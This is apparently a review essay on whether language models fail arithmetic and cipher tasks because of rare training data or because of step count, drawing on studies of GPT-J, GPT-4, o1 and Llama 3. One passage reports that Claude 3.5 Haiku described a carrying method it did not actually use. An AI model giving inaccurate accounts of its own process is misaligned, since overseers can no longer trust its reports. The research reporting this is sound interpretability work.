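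Razeghi and colleagues also tested seven conversions between units of time, ranking questions by how often the number occurred near the unit, such as 24 near "hours". With two examples, GPT-J answered 19.4% of the hours-to-minutes questions correctly, with a gap of 58 points between frequent and rare pairings. Converting decades into years was the exception, as the gap fell from 38.8 points with two examples to 2.9 with four and zero with eight.

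Converting decades into years only requires writing a zero after the number, and Razeghi and colleagues think the model had probably generalised, though they add that they may have counted the wrong thing. Accuracy with eight examples was 99.6%, which leaves little room for a gap between rare and common numbers. The result with two examples is more informative, because accuracy was only 76.5% and the model did worse on rare numbers.

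### Small, round and divisible numbers

The ten most common numbers under 100 are probably mostly single digits, along with 10 and perhaps 20, and the rarest are probably mostly above 60. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), which relates how often numbers appear to the internal states of three models, also describes frequent numbers as mostly small and rare ones as mostly large. The 77.6-point gap may therefore be largely a gap between questions like 3 times 37 and questions like 87 times 37. People also find sums with larger numbers harder, which is known as the problem-size effect.

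Round numbers are common, and multiplying by 10, 20 or 50 takes little more than a one-digit multiplication and appending a zero or two. Round numbers would therefore also raise accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers.

The pair 23 and 24 controls for size almost perfectly, but not for divisibility. 23 is prime and 24 has eight divisors, which could help a solver in several ways:

- Someone who knows that 12 times 18 is 216 can double it to get 24 times 18. No such shortcut exists for 23.
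- Multiples of 24 can only end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and multiples of 23 can end in any digit. A model that knows no more than this has half as many last digits to choose from.
- The answer 432 is the product of ten different pairs of whole numbers, and 414 is the product of six. A corpus therefore offers more occasions for 432 to appear as the answer to a multiplication.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how language models come to represent numbers during pretraining and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns mark whether a number is even and what its last digit is, and they grew steadily from the start of training on ordinary text. A model that represents numbers this way may do better with 24 and 50 than with 23 and 47, regardless of how often each number appears in the training data.

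Ranking by how often the first number and the answer appear together, instead of by the first number alone, widened the gap from 77.6 to 89.9 points. Frequency could explain this, because counting how often 23 appears near 414 comes closer to counting the multiplication fact itself. Size could also explain it. When the ranking uses only the first number, each tenth contains both small and large second numbers. Adding the answer moves pairs like 2 and 6 to the top and pairs like 97 and 4,753 to the bottom, so the second number is also small in the top tenth.

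In the published version of the study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues let both numbers range from 0 to 99 and counted how often numbers appear with a program that separates them from punctuation. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication was 25.5%, down from 35.9% in the earlier version, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 69.2 points. If GPT-J did as well as before on second numbers from 1 to 50, it got only about 15% right on the ones that the published version added. Nearly all of the added numbers are larger than the old ones, and most are rarer, so the drop could be due to size or frequency.

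In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J had memorised whole multiplications. They removed the combinations of two numbers and an answer that the model got right more than 85% of the time, assuming it had memorised them. Accuracy on the rest still rose with frequency. Recall of whole products is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the remaining questions still ranged from small numbers to large ones. In the discussion, they make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have eliminated every confound. Neither version's main text reports a comparison that holds size, roundness or divisibility constant.

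### How a size effect can look like a frequency effect

One imaginary model's accuracy depends only on size and equals 100 minus the first number, in percent. Another's depends only on frequency and rises by 40 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the count. The counts below are invented, but small numbers and round numbers are more common, as in real text.

| First number | Occurrences (millions) | Accuracy if only size matters | Accuracy if only frequency matters |
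|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 97% | 98% |
| 6 | 500 | 94% | 88% |
| 19 | 90 | 81% | 58% |
| 20 | 200 | 80% | 72% |
| 49 | 30 | 51% | 39% |
| 50 | 150 | 50% | 67% |
| 89 | 15 | 11% | 27% |
| 90 | 60 | 10% | 51% |

The most frequent quarter of these numbers is 3 and 6, and the least frequent quarter is 49 and 89. The gap between these quarters is 64.5 points for the model sensitive only to size and 60 points for the model sensitive only to frequency. An analyst who saw only the gap could not tell the models apart and would find a strong "frequency effect" in the model sensitive only to size.

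Comparing neighbouring numbers can separate the effects of size and frequency. In the table, 50 is five times as common as 49. The size model does one point worse on 50 than on 49, and the frequency model does 28 points better. With a real model, though, 50 might do better because it is round. A fair pair has to match on size, roundness and divisibility and differ only in frequency. For example, 365 and 355 are both odd multiples of 5 with one large prime factor (5 × 73 and 5 × 71), but 365 should be much more common because it is the number of days in a year. If a model multiplied better with 365 than with 355 over many second numbers, and the same held for other such pairs, size would not explain the difference.

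Such pairs are scarce below 100, which is a reason to use longer numbers, some of which are common because they appear as dates, prices or telephone codes. A tester could also use every number and fit a regression with separate terms for size, whether the number ends in zero, the number of divisors and the logarithm of frequency, much as Fischer's model has separate terms for mental operations. But for numbers below 100, these properties are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects.

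The 58-point gap on time conversions is better evidence for frequency than the multiplication gap is, because the conversions come closer to separating frequency from size. Every question about hours has the same multiplier, 60, so the second number cannot vary in size. The counts also depend on the unit, and 24, 48 and 72 are probably more common near "hours" than 23, 47 and 71 are. The gap is still not decisive, because small numbers of hours are common too, and because text often states that 24 hours is 1,440 minutes, which a model could have memorised.

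### How models calculate

For a model that answers immediately, whether larger numbers mean more work depends on what it does between reading the question and writing the answer. Researchers can now partly observe this.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, two Llama 3 models and a Pythia model. They ran a model on one question, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed, the component mattered. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

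Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in the smaller Llama 3 model is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others activate when the first number is even or the result ends in a certain digit. For 226 − 68, several rules each raise the probability of 158 a little, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the questions that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of only 29 points, because other rules still applied.

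They then compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. Rules did cover the sums it got wrong, and on average more neurons applied to them, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The sample is small and the difference slight, so this is only weak evidence that the model fails on sums when the rules that cover them are imprecise.

This account doesn't fit either explanation in its simple form. Because the model doesn't work through a chain of additions and carries, the number of steps a person needs can't be the direct cause of its errors. The frequency of a particular sum can't be the direct cause either, since the model doesn't look up stored answers. Such rules would produce errors like GPT-J's answer of 462 to 23 times 18. The correct answer is 414, so GPT-J got the number of digits, the first digit and the parity right, but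 the last two digits wrong.

Frequency could still matter by determining how precise each rule becomes. A rule for multiples of ten is trained on every round number in the corpus, and a rule for results between 150 and 180 gets more training examples than one for results between 4,150 and 4,180. Nikankin and colleagues did not compare the rules with corpus counts, but they tracked the rules through Pythia's training and found that they developed gradually. If more examples make the rules more precise, training on 86 and 88 should also improve accuracy on a rare number such as 87, because the same rules cover all three. Accuracy would then vary smoothly with size, even though frequency was the cause. Zbrodoff proposed something similar for people when she attributed most of the problem-size effect to practice.

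In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) traced how a more capable model added 36 and 59. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit with a kind of lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, although they found no such procedure.

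If the model adds this way, it should rarely get the last digit wrong, because it uses the same table entry for 36 + 59, 86 + 19 and every other sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The rough estimate is less reliable. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead of 95, so errors should often be exactly ten too low or too high, and more common where the estimate is less precise. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

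Their results also raise a problem for anyone who counts numbers in a corpus. The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in text with no written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Citations, price tables and astronomical measurements therefore also train the model to add 6 and 9. A count of "36 + 59" would miss nearly all of this training, and a count of 36 would include many uses that involve no addition.

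### Re-tests on open corpora

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model family of that name, repeated the test with the same range of numbers. All the models have the same design and were trained on the same text in the same order, so the researchers could count how often each number had occurred up to any point in training. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters could hardly do the arithmetic, even with 16 solved examples. In larger models accuracy rose with frequency, and on multiplication the accuracy gap between the most common and least common tenths of the numbers widened as training went on.

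The re-run shows that the correlation was not limited to GPT-J, but it has the same confound. The frequency explanation predicts a widening gap if the model benefits more and more from its extra practice with common numbers, but so does the demand explanation if models learn easy multiplications before hard ones.

No later re-run appears to have held number size constant, although the OLMo models' open training data would allow it. Huang and colleagues used infini-gram to estimate how often sums of two numbers under 100 occur in 210 billion tokens of that data, so that they could set a realistic frequency for their artificial tasks. They didn't compare common sums with rare ones.

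Research on word problems still combines number size and frequency. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a set of altered school mathematics problems, adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. A question that contains 3, 12 and 250 scores 0.48 + 1.08 + 2.40, or about 3.95. The paper gives two reasons to expect more errors at high scores: tokenizers split longer numbers, and larger numbers are rarer in training data. A single score can show that problems with larger numbers are harder, but not which reason is responsible.

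*Benford's Curse* (2025) found clearer evidence of a frequency effect in the digits of answers. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and 5% for 9. An OLMo pretraining corpus has a skew of this kind. When models made numerical errors, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly, and disabling the neurons responsible for the bias corrected some of the errors. Large numbers in a question may explain why a model makes an error, but they hardly explain why its wrong digits follow the corpus distribution. The effect is on how likely a model is to output a digit, though, and doesn't show that 23 is harder to multiply than 24 because it is rarer.

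### Newer models and calculators

Models from 2025 and 2026 make few mistakes on the sums that GPT-J often got wrong. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models that wrote out their calculation got between 97.7% and 99.6% of problems with two-digit numbers right. Even if every error fell on the rarest tenth of the numbers, accuracy on rare and common numbers could differ by at most about 23 points at the lower overall accuracy and 4 points at the higher.

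Accuracy fell with four and six digits but did not closely follow the number of carries. Some problems with long chains of carries were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. A sum like 9,999 + 1 has the longest possible chain for its length but a very regular pattern. A step count that treats every carry as equally hard would therefore rank some of these problems wrongly.

For much longer numbers, the frequency of the numbers themselves cannot matter, because random 20-digit and 40-digit numbers alike have almost certainly never appeared in the corpus. Yet all the leading models that *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested on addition, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the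 digits of the two numbers, which the paper links to tokenization. In the other, it gets a borderline carry wrong. For example, 45 + 54 becomes 109 if the model carries a 1 when the last digits add up to only 9, and 46 + 54 becomes 90 if it fails to carry when they add up to 10.

The borderline errors largely fit a constant, independent chance of failure at each borderline carry, although Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors were a poor model of long tasks in general. A tester can count the borderline carries from the item's digits, so this is demand in the strict sense. It is more specific than length, and how often either number appears in a corpus seems unlikely to predict it. The frequency of the task may still matter, since people rarely write out additions of 40-digit numbers.

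Reinforcement learning further weakens the link with the pretraining corpus. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to multiply on examples, only a minority of which showed the steps (10% or 25% in some runs). After pretraining, the models' most probable answers were almost never correct. After reinforcement learning, nearly all were, and the models wrote longer responses. In some runs, the pretrained models had already given correct answers about as often as the examples showed the steps, which suggests that they could multiply by writing out the steps but seldom did so. In these experiments, frequency in the pretraining data affected which way of answering a model preferred, and reinforcement learning changed that preference.

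A model with a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 models of three sizes wrote the calculation in Lean, a formal language, and a computer executed it. The test problems varied the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. Accuracy was higher with Lean at all three sizes, and it fell less as the numbers got longer. As the number of operations grew, accuracy fell less at only two of the three sizes, because the model still had to work out which quantities to combine.

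23 times 18 is no harder than 24 times 18 for the computer that runs the Lean program. But accuracy with Lean fell somewhat as the numbers got longer, and a model that uses a calculator has to copy each number into the program correctly.

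## Ciphers: separating rarity, output probability and number of steps

Rare numbers tend to be large, so arithmetic rarely separates cognitive demand from frequency. Shift ciphers separate the two better, because the most common shift, rot-13, also needs the most steps per letter. A tester can also make any string the answer, from ordinary English to gibberish. Prabhakar and colleagues chose the task for these reasons, and because a solver decodes each letter separately, so a tester can check every step.

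Four cipher shifts cover each combination of step count (few or many) and frequency (common or rare). McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode 100 English sentences at each shift without a chain of thought.

| Shift | Steps per letter, shorter way | In web text | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 1 | Common | 82% |
| rot-2 | 2 | Rare | 2% |
| rot-12 | 12 | Rare | Below 3% |
| rot-13 | 13 | Most common | About 50% |

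GPT-4's accuracy fell by 80 percentage points from rot-1 to rot-2, which adds one step per letter, but rose by almost 50 points from rot-2 to rot-13, which adds eleven. When GPT-4 answered directly, a cipher's frequency in training data mattered far more than the number of steps.

### Answers without a chain of thought

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, sorting, counting and forming acronyms. For most of these tasks, one simple procedure works on any input, so a person who can decode one rot-13 message can decode any other. They chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, because it's impossible to tell which items are harder if a model gets them all right. They only needed to compare common tasks with rare ones, so a plain prompt was enough, though better prompts would have raised the scores.

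On shift ciphers, GPT-4 reached 50% or more only at rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13, the three most common shifts in C4. It scored below 3% at the other 22 shifts. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at rot-13 and 0% at every other shift.

Frequency alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better at rot-1 (82%) and rot-3 (76%) than at rot-13, the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of forum posts and cipher tutorials from C4. Differences in the number of steps would also produce this order, but three shifts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

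"Embers of Autoregression" tested the effect of output probability using sentences that differed in probability but not in length. The first and most probable set was 100 sentences from the news site GlobalVoices. For the second set, a smaller language model, RoBERTa, replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. The third and least probable set was these altered sentences with all the words except the first and last shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the least probable. Because shuffling changes only the order of the words, rare words can't explain any difference between the second and third sets.

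Output probability also mattered outside ciphers. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was improbable. The probability of the input mattered less, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

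They also compared common and rare versions of the same task. The last row of the table is a check, because both of its versions are common.

| Task | Common version | Other version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 | 7/5 × x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Forming acronyms | From first letters | From second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Encoding into Pig Latin | Usual ending, -ay | Invented ending, -uv | 39% | 13% |
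| Sorting words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending | Descending | 82% | 80% |

The pair of formulas is the cleanest comparison. The common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the other has no special meaning. For x = 328, a solver multiplies by 9/5 to get 590.4 and adds 32, or multiplies by 7/5 to get 459.2 and adds 31. The steps are the same, but the answers differ, and the Celsius answers might be more common numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which both formulas had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. GPT-4 may have remembered particular temperature conversions rather than the formula, but that would also be an effect of frequency.

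Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order might be harder for any solver, regardless of training data. Results from sorting numbers help to rule this out. In C4, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order (95,942 against 629), but mentions of descending order are slightly more common than mentions of ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost as well in descending order as in ascending order, so reversing an order does not always hurt performance.

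Acronyms are less convincing evidence. To find the second letter of a word, a model has to know which letters a token contains, and Uzan and Pinter later found that GPT-4o had trouble locating letters in long tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that both of their models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, but a model that can spell a word may still be worse at picking out its second letter than its first.

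Pig Latin allowed a finer comparison because its versions differ only in what they add to words that start with a vowel. For other words, a speaker moves the opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", so "long" becomes "onglay". McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions in the Pile of the version that adds "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". GPT-4 encoded more accurately in the more common versions, with accuracy ranging from 23% to 42% among those that occur in the Pile. Its decoding accuracy didn't differ significantly between versions, probably because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

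### Answers with a chain of thought

Direct answers are of little use for measuring the effect of step count, because GPT-4 failed at nearly every rare shift, whether it needed two steps or twelve. A chain of thought raises accuracy enough to show a difference between shifts that need few steps and shifts that need many. Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2023 or 2024, decode single words one letter at a time.

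Each seven-letter test word consisted of a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token. Its score was the log probability that GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, gave it after the words "The word is". The words were sorted by score into five bins, from the most probable, with words like "mariner" and "shrines", to the least probable, with strings like "xcbrouw". GPT-4 tried to decode 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 answers.

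With a chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy averaged 32% and reflected all three factors. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12 and recovered toward rot-25, as expected if the model can shift letters in either direction and each step may introduce an error. At the same shift, accuracy was much higher for common words than for nonsense words. Accuracy also jumped at rot-13, which should be the hardest shift if only the number of steps matters. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

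To measure the factors together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability using the same curve as the Rasch formula. For a word encoded with shift k, and with P as the probability of a correct answer, it can be written as

log(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1 × (log probability of the coded word) + b2 × (log probability of the answer) + b3 × (frequency of the shift) + b4 × k + b5 × min(k, 26 − k)

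Each b is a weight estimated from GPT-4's answers. The last term counts steps in the shorter direction. The term with k alone allows for the possibility that GPT-4 only counts backward, and the log probability of the coded word controls for strange-looking input. If b5 were −0.2, ten extra steps would lower the left side by 2, which would take a word from a 70% chance of success to about 24%.

The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and both measures of step count were significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The probability of the coded word was not among them. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none.) The p-value for shift frequency overstates the evidence, because the regression treats the 12,500 answers as separate pieces of evidence, while the frequency measure takes only 25 values, one for each shift. Rot-13 has by far the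 highest value, so the weight on frequency depends largely on how well GPT-4 did at that one shift.

GPT-4 may also do better at rot-13 partly because it sometimes confuses the two directions. Prabhakar and colleagues found that from rot-20 to rot-23, the letters in its chains were often shifted the right number of places the wrong way. At rot-13, both directions give the same letter, so some of the jump might be unrelated to frequency.

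A breakdown of GPT-4's chains suggests that direction is not the main reason. The table covers the most and least probable bins at rot-4 and rot-13. A chain counts as right if its letters, joined, spell the correct word. Each row totals 100 words.

| Words | Shift | Right chain, right answer | Right chain, wrong answer | Wrong chain, right answer | Wrong chain, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
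| Most probable | rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Most probable | rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Least probable | rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Least probable | rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

Immunity to direction mistakes doesn't seem to explain the jump at rot-13, because the chains there weren't unusually accurate. They were right for 16 words in 100 in both bins, compared with 26 and 21 at rot-4. That is slightly worse, as expected from the larger number of steps, though the samples are small. The advantage of rot-13 came from right answers that followed wrong chains. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two routes to an answer at rot-13, one through the letters it wrote out and one directly from the coded word, which it had learned in pretraining, and that only the first was available at rot-4. The results on nonsense words support this. GPT-4 recovered from a wrong chain for 19 of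 them at rot-13 and for one at rot-4, and a preference for familiar words wouldn't help it produce an answer like "xcbrouw".

Output probability also acted mostly on the final answer. At rot-13, the chains were right equally often for common words and nonsense words, but the answers were right 70% of the time for common words and 26% for nonsense. GPT-4 was no better at the individual letters of a common word. It was better at turning a chain with mistakes in it into the right word. With nonsense words the same tendency did harm, and at rot-4 it gave a wrong answer after 14 of its 21 correct chains. (Prabhakar and colleagues write that the final answers were generally less accurate than the chains, but in three of these four groups they were more accurate.)

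GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when the same task used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues gave it sequences such as 5, 6, 13, 11 with a shift of 13 and a decoding formula that subtracts the shift and adds 26 if the result is negative. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect at every shift. They conclude that it had the reasoning ability needed to decode ciphers and that its failures with letters therefore have another cause.

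That conclusion is a little too strong, because the number version also requires less work. A solver doesn't need to know where each letter falls in the alphabet, and subtracting 13 takes one operation, just like subtracting 2. In an intermediate version, GPT-4 got the formula and a list of letter positions. It did better than with plain letters but still made errors, and its accuracy again peaked at rot-13. The number result shows that GPT-4 can apply the underlying rule, but not that counting through the alphabet is easy for it.

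Two smaller experiments show how much GPT-4 relied on the text it wrote. When GPT-4 was instructed to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy dropped to about the same level as when it answered directly. Many of its answers were then words related to the prompt, such as "encryption" and "Javascript". Mistakes in the worked example hardly affected accuracy, even when the example used rot-14 and the instructions described rot-13.

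### Ceilings and thinking tokens

A model that gets nearly everything right shows little difference in accuracy between rare and common items, even if one kind is much harder. Under the Rasch formula, a model with ability 1 scores about 99% on a common version of a task with difficulty −4 and about 95% on a rare version with difficulty −2. If the tester makes both versions harder by 3, the scores fall to about 88% and 50%. The difference in difficulty is still 2, but the gap in accuracy grows from 4 points to 38. This *ceiling effect* complicates comparisons between weak and strong models.

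In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested a preview version of the reasoning model o1, which still made enough mistakes for them to measure the effect of output probability. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Accuracy was also higher for more probable outputs in Pig Latin, list reversal and a task that involves swapping words like "the" with their neighbours. The size of the effect varied, and o1 did especially well on the word-swapping task.

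Scores near the ceiling hid the effect of task frequency until two of the tasks were made harder. The harder sorting task used only words that begin with "i", so the solver had to compare second or third letters. o1 then did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The harder cipher task compared rot-13 with rot-12 on sentences of different probabilities. o1 did about equally well at both shifts on the most probable sentences, and better at rot-13 on the others. Some of that lead may again be because the same shift both encodes and decodes rot-13.

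The number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought, is a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports this number. On all four tasks, o1 used more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable. As with second-letter acronyms, it also used far more for rot-12 than for rot-13, although its accuracy on the two was nearly identical.

On Pig Latin, the formulas and the original sorting task, o1 used almost the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions. The formulas matter most here because they were the best-matched pair in the 2023 study. GPT-4 failed completely on 7/5 × x + 31, while o1 handled it about as well as the Celsius conversion, so for that pair the effect of task frequency had disappeared in both accuracy and token use.

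McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways that a preference for probable text could survive training in reasoning. The model still generates its chains of thought by predicting text, and it may also favour reasoning that ends in a plausible-looking answer. They propose adding components that don't rely on probability, such as a Python interpreter.

### Measuring the prior in the model itself

GPT-2's log probabilities are a proxy for the probabilities another model assigns. A more direct approach is to look for the prior inside the model that makes the errors, as *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) does with Llama 3 8B. In one of its examples, the model decodes every letter of "infidel" correctly and then answers "infield".

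To measure the prior, the researchers had Llama 3 predict the answer before giving it the coded word, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible first token. They then converted the model's internal state after each of its 32 layers into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In most layers, these scores matched the prior on either nearly every question or almost none, so the prior seems to enter at particular layers.

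They tried to reduce its influence in two ways. They added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and they retrained a single layer on a few thousand examples whose answers did not appear in the test.

| Task | Unchanged model | Extra instruction | One layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

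Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed and that its prior led it away from the right answer. The extra instruction is good evidence for this in counting and acronyms, since it told the model nothing about how to do the task. The instruction barely helped with ciphers, so the evidence there comes almost entirely from retraining, which could have taught the model to decode. Zhang and colleagues reply that retraining helped much less on tasks where the prior should have little influence, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. But multiplication may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

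Their counting results bear more directly on whether demand or frequency makes an item hard. Before retraining, Llama 3 was accurate mainly when the number of letters was a multiple of ten. Retraining reduced this frequency effect, and accuracy then fell as the list got longer and required more counting.

Task frequency is also measured by a proxy, the number of times C4 mentions each shift. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, instead estimate a model's own preferences among shifts by giving it strings of random letters and asking which shift produced them. No shift turns random letters into English, so the strings contain no evidence for any answer, and any preference must come from the model.

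For each string, they divide the probability the model gives to each shift from 0 to 25 by the probability of a reference shift, then take the natural logarithm. They treat the result as the sum of the model's fixed preference for that shift, any evidence in the string, and noise. When the strings contain no evidence about the shift, the estimated preference is close to the average of these values over many strings. If the values for shift 3 were 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 on three such strings, the estimated preference would be about 2, which means the model would give shift 3 about seven times the probability of the reference shift.

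Cheng and colleagues found that preferences among shifts were far from even in all three small models they tested. Two Gemma 3 models favoured low shifts, and the larger one strongly preferred a shift of 3, which Cheng and colleagues connect with the traditional Caesar cipher. Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to higher shifts. Given these differences, one set of corpus counts may not fit every model. The preference for 3 may not come from ciphers, though, because small numbers are common in all kinds of text. The experiment also measures which shift a model names, which may not be the shift it decodes best.

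### GPT-4o, o3-mini and newer models

Two studies by researchers outside the original group tested later models. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o texts in English and in nonsense words at several shifts. With an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o wrote out its letter mappings when it decoded. Each figure below is based on 25 texts, so one text changes it by 4 points.

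| Texts to decode | rot-3 | rot-6 | rot-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

On English, accuracy fell as the shift increased, but this fits both rarity and step count, because rot-3 is the most common of the three shifts as well as the smallest. On nonsense words, accuracy didn't fall steadily, which doesn't support the step-count explanation, though the samples are too small to rule it out.

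The gap between English and nonsense is much larger. Musawi and Lu attribute it to contamination, and suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how certain English words look in code. The gap shrank from 72 points at rot-3 to 40 at rot-6 and 36 at rot-9. Few people use rot-6 or rot-9, so if memorisation were the whole explanation, the gap should have nearly vanished there. Memorised words may account for some of the extra gap at rot-3, but a preference for probable answers better explains the remaining gap. Nonsense words also tend to split into more tokens, which could have made them harder.

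*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested a method of writing prompts on the words built by Prabhakar and colleagues. The table gives accuracy over all 25 shifts, with 25 words per shift, when the prompt only named the task and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% |
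| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% |

At high effort, o3-mini made 10 mistakes on 625 words. Even if all 10 fell on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy there would be 98.2%, against 100% on the three common ones, so task frequency can hardly have affected its accuracy on these words. But the researchers used only words from the most probable of the five bins, where o1 showed no frequency effect either. An effect might have appeared with nonsense words.

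Chen and colleagues also compared their prompts with the simple one at each shift. For the largest non-reasoning models, their prompts helped more at rare shifts than at common ones. They think the prompts reminded the models what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. However, a model that already does well at rot-1 and rot-3 has less room to improve there. At rot-10, GPT-4o often got the positions of "s" and "t" wrong, which has no obvious connection to how common rot-10 is.

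Neither study shows whether the effects persist in the frontier models of 2026. The evidence on output probability comes from models released by the end of 2024, including one reasoning model, o1. The evidence on task frequency extends to o3-mini, released in January 2025, which was close to perfect on the easiest words. To test whether a newer model still favors probable answers, a tester would need nonsense words, texts long enough to cause mistakes, and a count of thinking tokens. The tester would also have to turn off code execution, because a program decodes every shift and every word equally well.

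### One artificial task and borrowed counts

Errors on ciphers may be a poor guide to errors on ordinary test items, since few people need a language model to decode rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single task and argue that the factors are hard to separate in most others. McCoy and colleagues answer this concern better, because they found effects in the same direction on sorting, formulas, acronyms and Pig Latin. Other researchers found similar gaps on tasks with altered rules, such as base-9 addition.

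Those replies support the claim that the effects are general, but not any estimate of their size. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that would make GPT-4 fail and sentences at the extremes of probability. The fall from 51% to 13% shows how much output probability can matter when a model is unreliable and the answer is gibberish. Few benchmark answers are gibberish, and many are a single number or letter, so output probability probably explains much less of the variation in difficulty there.

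The other main objection is that the measures rest on assumptions about GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so Prabhakar and colleagues had to assume that shifts are about as common there as in C4, and that GPT-4 assigns high probability to the same words as GPT-2. The second assumption hardly matters at the extremes, since any model trained on English will assign "mariner" a higher probability than "xcbrouw", but it could matter for the three bins in between. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model's own probabilities, and they still find that the prior influences its answers.

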